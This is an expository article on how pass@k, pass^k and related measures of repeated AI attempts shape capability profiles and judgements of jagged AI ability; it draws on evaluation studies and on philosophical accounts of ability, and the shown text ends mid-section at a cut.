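# Peak and reliable performance as measures of uneven AI capability

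## Attempts, success rates and the measures built on them

An AI system built on a large language model may succeed at a task on one run and fail at the same task on the next, so describing its capability requires deciding which runs count. An attempt here means one complete run on one task, ending in success or failure. Peak performance is what the system achieves in its best attempt out of many, and reliable performance is what it achieves on nearly every attempt. The choice between them can greatly change how capable a system appears. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported that Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred attempts at each.

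AI abilities are also uneven from one subject to the next. A capability profile lists a system's scores across domains, and jaggedness is how uneven that profile is relative to a human one. Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" in 2023 after a field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved the work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has used the phrase "jagged intelligence". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) builds on both and treats jaggedness as an information problem, in which users need to know how reliable the system is on their particular task but typically see only an overall score.

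A low score in some domain can mean that the system cannot do the tasks, or that it can do them only occasionally. The difference may matter for safety. Misuse risk is the risk that people use an AI system to cause serious harm, and autonomy risk is the risk that an AI system causes serious harm through its own unsanctioned or mistaken action. The same measure, whether peak or reliable performance, may not be useful for judging both risks.

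### Why the same task can end differently

A language model writes in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation. To produce each token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and a procedure called the decoder picks one token. The model adds this token to the text and repeats the process. If z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j.

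*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next steps: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a clarifying question or deny the request. At temperature 1, their scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. A decoder that always takes the top token will look up the order every time, while one that samples from these probabilities will do something else in more than a third of runs. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the leading token and raising it spreads probability out, so the chance of an order lookup is 87% at temperature 0.5 and 45% at temperature 2.

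In a chat, a different token may change only the wording. An agent is a system that uses the model to call tools and act over many steps. It turns the model's text into actions, so a difference of a few characters can change what it does. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a data agent filters a database for active records in one run and for active and pending records in another, so everything it does afterwards starts from a different result.

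Outputs still vary when the temperature is set to zero, where by convention the decoder always takes the top-scoring token. The root cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so a sum depends on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, while subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, includes a short program that adds the same eight numbers in shuffled orders and gets 102 different totals.

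Rounding changes the answer between runs only if the order of additions changes. According to Thinking Machines, the order changes because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits up its sums. Batch size depends on server traffic, which no single user controls. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same account of how this affects the output. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can swap them, and the texts diverge from that point. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum of the Thinking Machines post, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different completions, and only one after the engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer mattered.

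So engineers can remove this source of variation. They can also make sampling repeatable by fixing the seed of the random-number generator, provided they hold the model, input and software constant. These steps are not enough for agents because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the seed cannot prevent a web page from changing or a tool from timing out.

### Success probability

The success probability, p, is the share of attempts at one task that a given system would pass in the long run. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that p is a fixed number for a fixed task, though usually an unknown one. The outcome can vary randomly between attempts while p stays the same. p also depends on the system, settings and grader together, so changing the temperature, tools or marking scheme can change it.

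Values of p vary widely, even within one benchmark. Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with automatic tests. p was 0.9 for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, 0.17 for one that sums the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for one that undoes a simple scrambling of text in groups of three characters. These differences in p are variance between tasks, whereas variance across attempts is the difference in outcomes when the same system repeats the same task.

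### Pass@1, pass@k, pass^k and best-of-n

The plainest measure is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. For one task it is simply p.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k if they are independent of one another, so for one task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The idea of scoring a system over several attempts came out of program synthesis, where candidates are easy to check. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) had a system translate pseudocode into programs and used test cases to check them, so it made sense to let the system keep trying. With a limit of 100 compilations, their search method got 44.7% of programs right, compared with 25.6% for the system's top translation alone. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) also scores its methods by the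 fraction of problems solved within a given number of attempts. Chen and colleagues took the name pass@k from Kulal's group and supplied the statistics that later work relies on. They justified the measure by arguing that generating many samples and keeping one that passes roughly imitates how programmers try things, run tests and fix what breaks.

Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. For one task

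pass^k = p^k.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a customer service benchmark. An agent handles requests from a simulated customer, such as returning one item and exchanging two others, while following the shop's or airline's written rules. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer what the customer needed to know. A company running such an agent will meet the same kind of request repeatedly, but it cannot serve one customer eight times and keep the best conversation. Yao and colleagues therefore associate pass@k with discovering solutions and pass^k with reliability and consistency. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even when its mean score looks strong.

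In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues ran the agent at temperature 0 and the simulated customer, itself a language model, at temperature 1. Much of the variation between attempts therefore comes from the customer wording the same request differently. Pass^k on this benchmark reflects how consistently the agent handles those differences, as well as any inconsistency of its own.

Current agent benchmarks use both families of measures. *T1-Bench* (2026) reports pass@k to measure whether an agent can succeed at least once, and pass^k to measure consistency. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1. A ratio of 1 means that the agent always succeeds on any task where it succeeds at all.

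Best-of-n is a procedure that makes n attempts and delivers the one ranked highest by some selection method. Its success rate depends on the verifier, which is whatever distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones, such as a test suite, a proof checker or an expert. With a perfect verifier, the success rate equals pass@n. With random selection it is no better than pass@1, and real selection methods usually fall between the two. For example, a later version of Codex solved 77.5% of HumanEval when the benchmark's own tests were used to select from 100 samples, and 44.5% when the sample with the highest average log-probability per token was selected instead.

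### Estimating the measures from a limited number of runs

Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators have to work from c successes in n runs. One could run each task k times and see whether anything passes, but Chen and colleagues warn that this estimate can have high variance. They made 200 runs per problem instead, for values of k up to 100, and used all of them. Imagine drawing k of the n runs at random. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and C(n − c, k) of those draws contain only failures. The estimate for one task is therefore

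pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Yao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to draws that contain only successes, which gives

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k).

For a whole benchmark, one computes the estimate task by task and then averages.

Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that their average over many repetitions of the evaluation equals the true value. Substituting the observed rate c/n for p in the formulas gives biased estimates. For a task with p = 0.5, the true pass^5 is 0.5^5, or 3.1%. Some ten-run evaluations of this task will record six or seven successes and others three or four. Because the fifth power grows so steeply, the high counts raise the average estimate more than the low counts reduce it. The average is 6.7%, more than twice the true value. For pass@5 the substitution gives estimates that are too low, averaging 93.3% when the true value is 96.9%. Milletarì and Kundu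 describe the mistake as drawing runs with replacement, so that the same success can be counted more than once in a set of five.

No estimator can compensate for too few runs. The formulas need n to be at least k, and a task with no recorded successes gets an estimated pass@k of zero for every k, whatever its real p. For the unscrambling problem, with p around 0.005, a set of 200 runs would contain no successes about 37% of the time, even though the true pass@100 is about 39%.

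Extra runs can't replace extra tasks either. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The standard error of the mean score, as an estimate for the wider population of tasks, was 0.073 when they accounted for which runs came from the same task, and 0.025 when they wrongly treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks. More runs make the estimate for each task in the benchmark more precise, but provide no information about tasks outside it.

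### How the choice of measure reshapes a profile

Suppose a system has a 90% chance of success on each task in one domain and a 30% chance on each task in another. The table shows its expected scores in both domains, from the strictest measure to the most lenient.

| Measure | First domain | Second domain | Difference in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass^10 | 34.9% | 0.0006% | 34.9 | 59,049 |
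| pass^2 | 81% | 9% | 72 | 9 |
| pass@1 | 90% | 30% | 60 | 3 |
| pass@2 | 99% | 51% | 48 | 1.9 |
| pass@10 | about 100% | 97.2% | 2.8 | 1.03 |

At pass@10 the profile is almost flat, so someone who can make ten attempts and recognise a good one would hardly notice that the system is weaker in the second domain. At pass^10, which requires all ten attempts to succeed, the system is unreliable in the first domain and almost always fails in the second. The peak measure flattens the same system's profile, while the reliability measure steepens it.

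"Steepens" is accurate for the ratio between the two domains' scores, which keeps growing with k. The difference in percentage points widens to 72 at pass^2 and then narrows, because both scores approach zero. Similarly, although the success rates converge under pass@k, the ratio between the failure rates is larger at pass@10 than at pass@1. All ten attempts fail in about one in ten billion sets of ten in the first domain and about one in 35 in the second. Any single index of jaggedness therefore depends on the scale as well as the measure.

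### What an average hides

The first example assumed that all tasks in a domain are equally hard for the system. A different problem arises when they aren't. Suppose the system scores 50% at pass@1 in two domains. In the uniform domain, every task has p = 0.5. In the split domain, the system always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the other half. Judged only by average scores, the two domains look equally difficult.

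The uniform and split domains differ sharply over ten attempts. Pass@10 is 99.9% in the uniform domain, because the chance of ten failures in a row is one in 1,024, and 50% in the split domain, where trying again never helps. Pass^10 is 0.1% in the uniform domain and 50% in the split domain. A user with a good verifier would much prefer the uniform domain, while a user who needs dependable results would prefer the split domain, at least after finding out which half of the tasks succeed.

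An average therefore cannot show whether failure lies in the attempt or in the task. The algebra makes the same point. Write m for the average of p over the tasks. The outcome of one attempt at a randomly chosen task has variance m(1 − m), and this splits into two parts:

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The first part is variance across attempts and the second is variance between tasks. The total is 0.25 in both domains, but it is all variance across attempts in the uniform domain and all variance between tasks in the split domain. Pass@1 determines the total but not how it divides between the two parts. Measuring the division requires repeated runs. In principle two per task are enough, because the benchmark's pass^2 minus the square of its pass@1 equals the variance of p. This is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 in the uniform domain and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 in the split domain.

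For the same reason, a benchmark's average pass@1 is not enough to calculate its pass@k. For k above 1, putting the average into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives the right answer only if every task has the same success rate p. If the rates differ, this overstates pass@k, and putting the average into p^k understates pass^k.

The τ-bench results show how large the error can be. GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if every task had been equally hard for it, and 61% if it had always succeeded on some tasks and never on the rest. The measured figure was just under 25%. Yao and colleagues rightly present the drop from 61% as a sign of inconsistency, but it is much smaller than it would have been with equally hard tasks, so a good part of the failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Some of these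 failures may not have been the agent's fault. When Yao and colleagues checked 40 failed conversations by hand, they found that four stemmed from typing errors or ambiguities in the instructions to the simulated customer, which they then corrected.

The variance across attempts also depends on how an engineer sets the system up. If every source of variation were removed, each task would end the same way every time, so every p would be 0 or 1, and pass@1, pass@k and pass^k would be equal. In Gans's formal model, the AI always returns its single best guess, with an error that depends on how far the question lies from anything it has learned, so a second attempt would repeat the first. In real systems, engineers can raise or lower the variation. Chen and colleagues found that for one small version of Codex, a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100, since more varied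 samples make it more likely that at least one works. A peak score and a single-attempt score for the same model may therefore come from different settings.

Training can also shift the balance. Milletarì and Kundu compared a version of Alibaba's Qwen model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards successful attempts, on about 500 business tasks. The average success rate rose in all five business areas tested, for instance from 48% to 62% in banking support. Pass@5 and pass@20 changed little, within statistical error, while the estimates of pass^k rose. They interpret this as the model becoming more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve, without becoming able to solve many new ones.

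## Whether one success shows an ability

Peak performance depends on one good attempt out of many, so using it to measure capability assumes that one success shows what a system can do. Philosophers have doubted this about people. In 1975 Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life and can't do it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) quotes Kenny's explanation that the player does not have the ability to hit the bull.

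Kenny was attacking the idea that ability is a kind of possibility, so that people are able to do something if they do it in at least one possible situation of the relevant kind. Whatever actually happens is possible, so a single success would prove the ability. An AI system would then count as able to do any task on which its success probability p is above zero. Such a system will eventually succeed if it makes enough independent attempts, so its pass@k approaches 100% as k grows.

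Kenny's other example is a pack of cards. Someone drawing from it can pick, on request, a card that is either red or black. They can't pick a red card on request, or a black one, because they have no control over which they get, even though about half of their attempts will succeed.

### Luck, opportunity and reliability

The philosopher Alfred Mele distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability. Anyone who has rolled a six with a fair die was able to do so in the simple sense, because they did it. Intentional ability also requires some control over the result, though philosophers disagree about how much.

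The distinction between general and specific ability concerns opportunity instead. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a trained tennis player has the specific ability to serve when she is standing at the service line with a racket and a ball. When she is miles from any court and has no racket, she lacks the specific ability but keeps the general one. A coding agent that has lost its connection to its tools is in a similar position, so its failure reveals little about whether it can write the program. Kenny's darts player, by contrast, has a dart, a board and a clear throw but lacks the general ability.

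A general ability may also be narrow. Simon Kittle calls an ability local if someone can exercise it only in a small range of circumstances. For example, a player might be able to serve only on a good court in still air. A model that solves a problem under one wording of the prompt and fails under most others would also have a local ability.

Neither one failure nor one lucky success shows whether someone has an ability. A good golfer who misses an easy putt can surely still sink putts like that. Her miss is a counterexample to one popular theory, which holds that having an ability means you would succeed if you tried.

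Some newer accounts instead base ability on how often people succeed across a range of situations. On Romy Jaster's "success view", as simplified by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people have an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. Other philosophers keep the link with possibility but require reliable success across a set of nearby possible situations. The golfer meets these conditions, but the darts player doesn't. This kind of reliability resembles p more than pass@k, except that a golfer faces different distances and slopes, whereas repeated attempts at a benchmark task keep the task the same.

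Ordinary usage suggests that how high a success rate must be to show an ability depends on the task. A golfer who sinks 30% of her one-foot putts is bad at putting, but a professional baseball player who gets a hit in 30% of his at-bats is very good at batting. So a success rate of 5% doesn't by itself tell us whether someone has an ability.

### When a model has a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this philosophical work to AI without assuming that models are agents. Roughly, they propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". To show why reliability matters, they imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. UNIFORM could produce a correct answer to any question, because it could produce any text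 at all. But they think it is able to do very little.

Two parts of their full definition matter for unreliable systems. First, the model needs to succeed reliably only under some set of background conditions, which include the prompt and the sampling procedure. Second, an output counts only if the best explanation for it is that the model was directed at the task, which is all they mean by "trying".

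One proposed test of whether a success shows an ability is whether the output changes when the question changes in a relevant way, and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer, but it would also answer 57 if the question were 24 + 34, so it wasn't adding.

Suppose a system has p = 0.05 on every task in some domain. Under the definition, whether it has the capability depends on what happens in the other 95% of attempts. If it refuses the task in all of them, it has the capability, because it succeeds whenever it tries. Harding and Sharadin describe the effect of some safety training this way, arguing that training on human preferences makes models much less likely to try to produce hate speech but no less able to produce it when they try.

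If the system tries every time and still fails in 95% of attempts, it is unreliable under those conditions, but it might do better under others. If prompting it to reason step by step raised its success rate to 90%, it would have had the capability all along. It would lack the capability if no prompt or setting helped.

Repeated sampling creates a difficulty for this account. A sampling procedure could make 100 attempts and deliver one that passes a test suite. If the attempts are independent and p = 0.05, at least one succeeds 99.4% of the time, so the system would seem to be capable. Harding and Sharadin suggest that when the software around a model is especially complex, the combination should count as a new model. The capability would then belong to the model and the test suite together. But they regard the boundary of a model as largely a matter of convention, so their definition leaves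 some room for choice.

Their test for trying also needs adjusting for such a system, whose output may vary between runs on the same input. An evaluator would have to compare how often each answer appears for different inputs. For example, 57 might appear in 5% of runs for 23 + 34 but hardly ever for 24 + 34, which would suggest that the system is responding to the numbers.

### Competence and performance

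Failures can mislead as well. Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's competence (its underlying knowledge or capacity) from its performance (how it behaves on a particular occasion). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who knows the past tense of "swim" but accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday".

Firestone also describes how researchers test for hidden competence. Babies drop their toys as though they didn't know objects fall. But when psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated unsupported, the infants stared longer at the floating ones. Poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Removing an obstacle can also suggest that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because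 they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance for language models as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic. They object that researchers readily use the distinction to discount models' successes but seldom use it to excuse models' failures.

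They give several examples of failures that conceal competence:

- Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The models often did worse on this question than when the researchers simply compared the probabilities that they assigned to the two sentences.
- An experimental model called Huginn can refine its internal state many times before it answers. One test sentence described someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because the "____ were too big". Huginn preferred "jars" after a few rounds of refinement and "glow sticks" after more.
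- A network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, can learn a general method and still give wrong answers because memorised ones interfere.

In the first two examples, researchers identified an obstacle and saw better results once they removed it. Nineteen failures in twenty attempts under the same settings don't point to any particular obstacle. Random sampling might be one, and an evaluator could check by lowering the temperature. If the outcome depends on a single token, a lower temperature will make success more frequent when the right token is already the likeliest, and less frequent when another token is much likelier. Only more frequent success would suggest that sampling was hiding a competence.

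Excusing the speaker who said "swimmed" need not be unfair to models, because that speaker normally gets the word right. If someone said "swam" only once in twenty tries, listeners would doubt that they knew the past tense, and a model with the same record gives similar grounds for doubt. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the worry that people's errors are excused while models' errors are not, citing the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. It suggests that playing down some of the models' errors might be reasonable if something is interfering with an ability that they have.

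### Typical and maximum performance

Psychologists make a related distinction, associated with Lee Cronbach's work on testing, between typical and maximum performance. In studies of work, typical performance is what people do from day to day, and maximum performance is what they can do when they try as hard as possible. Measures of the two on the same task may correlate only weakly, so someone who does well in a job interview or a short trial may do less well in the job itself.

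Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli proposed a model of the difference between typical and maximum performance in 1988, and Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested it on 138 people doing an internet search task. Motivation rose significantly under conditions designed to produce maximum performance. Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that ability was more strongly related to maximum than to typical performance. This gives some support to testing people at full effort to find out what they can do.

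The comparison with human tests of maximum effort gives only weak support to judging a language model by the best of many attempts. A typist working flat out in a timed test can usually reach a similar speed again. But the best of a model's 100 attempts comes from the same settings as the other 99, and the next attempt is no more likely to match it than any of those were. A larger budget of reasoning tokens would be a better parallel to human effort. Millière and Rathkopf note that it can improve results on difficult mathematics and science problems. An evaluator could give the model that larger budget and measure how often it succeeds, which would show how reliable the model is at maximum effort.

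### Passing by guesswork

Peak measures face a more basic objection when a test has short answers, because a system can pass by guessing given enough attempts. A random guess on a four-option question has p = 0.25. A system that knows nothing about the subject would therefore score about 94% at pass@10 (1 − 0.75^10, the chance that at least one of ten guesses is right) and about one in a million at pass^10. The guesser is like Kenny's card-picker, who is certain to draw a card of one colour or the other but can't choose which.

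Guessing takes more attempts when there are more possible answers, but it can still succeed. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing gives about 1% at pass@10 and 63% at pass@1,000. Models can also improve their odds by ruling out implausible answers. A model that can't solve a problem but can rule out all but 20 answers has p = 0.05 if it picks from those at random.

A system is extremely unlikely to produce a long valid proof by chance. If UNIFORM had a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its probability of writing any particular proof of 1,000 tokens would be about one in 10^4,699. Many other proofs might be valid, but they would still make up a vanishingly small share of the possible texts. Even a system that chose among ten plausible options at each step, only one of which worked, would get through 30 steps by luck about once in 10^30 attempts. A single valid proof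 of this length therefore rules out blind luck, while a single correct answer to a multiple-choice question does not. The model may still have memorised the proof, since a proof checker will accept one copied from the training data.

One reply to the objection is to count an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Suppose a model reasons its way to the right option in 5% of its attempts at a four-option question and guesses in the rest. It picks the right option in about 29% of attempts, and its pass@10 is about 97%, barely above the random guesser's 94%. If only correctly reasoned attempts count, its pass@10 is 40% and the guesser's is zero, which makes the difference between the two systems much clearer.

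This reply makes grading harder, because graders have to assess the reasoning as well as check the answer against a key. The written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the answer. Graders would also need to accept valid methods that no human would use. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's competence merely because it solves problems differently from people.

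Changing the questions can sometimes expose bad reasoning without anyone reading it. Harding and Sharadin cite work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, but much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples the researchers had designed so that the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

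### One success in twenty tries

Suppose an evaluator runs a system twenty times on one task and sees one success. The natural estimate of p, the system's chance of success on each run, is 5%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval extends from about 0.1% to 25%. If p is near 25%, the system would probably succeed again within a few runs, but if it is near 0.1%, the system would probably need hundreds. The evaluator needs more runs to tell whether the success was as isolated as the darts player's.

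If more runs confirm a success rate of about 5%, Kenny's view implies that the system lacks the ability, because nobody can get a success from it on request. Jaster's view implies the same unless 5% is a high enough proportion for the task. Harding and Sharadin would need to know whether the system was trying in the other attempts and whether different conditions would make it reliable. They also let the reliability threshold vary with the capability, and note that any success at all may be a concern for harmful capabilities such as producing hate speech.

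On the competence view, the failures are not evidence that the system lacks the ability until someone has looked for an obstacle that could have caused them. The success is also weak evidence if the system could have guessed or memorised the answer. A psychologist would treat the 5% success rate as typical performance if the runs used the system's everyday settings, but would still not know the system's maximum performance.

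These verdicts are about the system alone. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it, and suggest that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that can't create it by itself. At p = 0.05, a person who can make many independent attempts and recognise a correct result can get one almost whenever they want. Similarly, Kenny's card-picker could produce a red card on request if he could look at each card and keep drawing.

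## How much of the unevenness between domains is variance across attempts

A capability profile compares averages over many tasks, so one lucky or unlucky attempt affects it much less than it affects a judgement about a single task. How much of a profile's unevenness comes from variance across attempts depends on how much the attempts vary and how many go into each average.

The earlier split of variance between tasks and attempts gains a third part when the tasks belong to domains. If someone picks a domain at random, then a task in it, and makes one attempt, the variance of the outcome is

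variance of the domain averages + average variance of p within a domain + average of p(1 − p).

These terms measure differences between domains, between tasks in the same domain, and between attempts at the same task. For the system described earlier, with a 90% chance on every task in one domain and 30% on every task in another, the total variance is 0.24. Domains contribute 0.09, attempts 0.15, and tasks nothing. Attempts account for 62.5% of the variance in single outcomes, even though the 60-point gap between the domains is real.

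Averaging scores reduces attempt noise, the chance variation in a score from one attempt to another, but does not reduce the gap between the domains. With 100 tasks in each domain and one attempt at each task, attempt noise would give the stronger domain's average a standard deviation of 3 points and the weaker domain's average one of 4.6 points.

### A profile of five business areas

The business tasks on which Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model give a rough idea of the three shares. Before fine-tuning, the model's average success rate ranged from 45.7% in consulting services to 64.0% in retail. Milletarì and Kundu also give a standard error for each average, which depends on how much the tasks in that area differ. Assuming 20 runs per task, the fewest needed to estimate pass@20, these figures imply the following split.

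| Source of variance in one outcome | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | about 2% | about 1% |
| Task | about 45% | about 58% |
| Attempt | about 53% | about 41% |

The domain share is small partly because all five areas involve similar office work, and the estimate is very uncertain because there are only five. The share could be much larger in a profile that included both mathematics and visual puzzles. The fall in the attempt share fits Milletarì and Kundu's view that fine-tuning made the model more consistent.

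Differences between attempts accounted for about half the variance in single outcomes before fine-tuning, but only about 1% of the variance among the five domain averages. Each average covers roughly 100 tasks and at least 2,000 runs, which reduces the noise from attempts to about 0.8 points. With only one run per task, that noise would have been about 3.6 points and would have accounted for about a fifth of the variance among the averages. The choice of tasks would still matter with any number of runs, because a different hundred tasks from the same domain would typically move its average by about 3 points.

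### Repeated runs on programming problems

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how variance splits between tasks and attempts for 16 models within a single domain. They took recent programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site with an automatic judge, and ran each model five times on every problem with each of two prompts. They dropped one problem with missing responses, which left 99 problems and 15,840 judged runs.

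Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation, which is the variance of p between problems divided by the total variance of outcomes. It equals the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same problem. It is 1 when each problem has the same result on every attempt, as in the split domain described earlier, and 0 when every problem has the same p, as in the uniform domain.

The median was 0.744 across 14 models, after Zhou and colleagues excluded two whose settings were inconsistent. Differences between attempts therefore accounted for about a quarter of the variance in single outcomes. Individual models ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo. With the shorter of the two prompts, the median was 0.77.

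The raw results show a similar pattern. Averaged over all 16 models, 79.7% of problems gave the same result on all five runs. Some of those problems probably had a p between 0 and 1, since a model with p = 0.9 would pass five times in a row 59% of the time. But if p were usually near 0.5, very few problems would have given five identical results.

Running the benchmark more often could add only a little precision to predictions of performance on new problems. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for these predictions by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any of the 14 models. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 99 problems.

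These results may not carry over to other settings. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0.3 and expect attempt variance to depend on it, while researchers who measure pass@k often use 0.6 to 1.0. The problems also tended to be either easy or very hard for a given model, and a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would show more variation between attempts. Each run was one request for a Python program. An agent that takes many steps has more chances to go wrong, which may partly explain the higher share of variance across attempts in Milletarì and Kundu's business tasks.

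### Unevenness and run noise across benchmarks

A study that repeats its tests in several domains can directly compare variation between domains with variation across attempts. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on six benchmarks covering arithmetic puzzles, programming, questions that require several documents, university science, very hard exam questions and sonnets. The target was 30 runs of each model on each benchmark, though some combinations had fewer. The study also tested ten reasoning strategies, such as searching a tree of partial solutions, on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano.

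They measure unevenness and instability separately. Both measures start by standardising a model's scores on each benchmark against the other models' scores. "Global noise" is the variance of a model's standardised scores over all benchmarks and runs, so it is high for a model that does unusually well on some benchmarks and unusually badly on others. "Run noise" is the variance between runs of the same benchmark, averaged over benchmarks.

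Potatmitis and colleagues report a significant negative correlation between global noise and run noise across models, which would mean that more uneven models tend to be steadier from run to run. But in their table of model results, the two measures rise together, with a rank correlation of about 0.93. Every model's run noise is also larger than its global noise, which should hardly be possible, since global noise includes the variation between runs. The table and the definitions can't both be right, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about how unevenness and instability are related.

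Even if unevenness across benchmarks does correlate negatively with variance between runs, the correlation could be partly arithmetic. A model that scores close to 0% on some benchmarks and close to 100% on others is very uneven, but its results have little room to vary between runs, because the variance of a pass/fail result with success rate p is p(1 − p), which is small when p is near 0 or 1.

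Potatmitis and colleagues also analysed individual questions, splitting the variance in results into parts for benchmarks, systems, questions, combinations of these, repeats and the number of tokens used. Repeats explained only 0.6% of the variance in the comparison of models and 1.2% in the comparison of strategies, while 26.7% and 24.8% remained unexplained.

Attempts may vary considerably even when the repeat effect is small. In this analysis, a repeat effect is a shift shared by a whole run of a benchmark, such as slightly better results than usual on all its questions. A model that passes question 12 on one run and question 40 on another, with the same total each time, adds nothing to it. Independent luck on each question largely cancels out over a run, and with 50 to 109 questions per benchmark, it would by itself produce a repeat effect of roughly 0.3% to 0.6%, close to the figure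 for models.

Variance across attempts at the same question should fall almost entirely in the unexplained quarter, because the analysis already accounts for each system's average result on each question. What remains is mainly the difference between that average and the result of a particular run. Potatmitis and colleagues do not interpret the quarter this way, and they leave variance within problems to future work. But a quarter is close to the 25.6% that Zhou and colleagues report for the median model, which makes this reading more plausible. Part of the unexplained quarter may be grading noise, since a language model marked the exam questions.

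Zhou and colleagues expect variance across attempts to approach zero as the temperature does. But when Potatmitis and colleagues ran three strategies at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, scores varied about as much between runs at 0 as at 0.7. Those strategies call the model many times, which gives small rounding differences more chances to grow than a single request for a program does, and some of the strategies also make random choices of their own.

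### Changes of wording

Repeated runs normally use the same prompt, but users word their questions in different ways. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding typing errors, extra spaces or quotation marks around the prompt, or by paraphrasing. They divided the variance in each model's results into stable differences among questions and changes that occurred when the same question was worded differently.

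Changes in wording accounted for more than about 25% of the variance for the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and roughly half for most of the open-weight models. By benchmark, the share was over half for MMLU and GPQA, which test knowledge, while differences between questions dominated on tests of logic and mathematical word problems.

Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question once, so their figures combine the effect of wording with variation across attempts. They therefore treat the figures as upper bounds on the effect of wording. Running each version several times would separate the two. Until someone does that, a model that fails a question on every attempt in a study with fixed prompts might be unable to answer it at all, or only unable to answer it in that wording.

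### The jaggedness index

A profile also needs a common scale, because a score of 80% might be poor on one test and exceptional on another. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring scores in human standard deviations. For each task type in a profile, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation:

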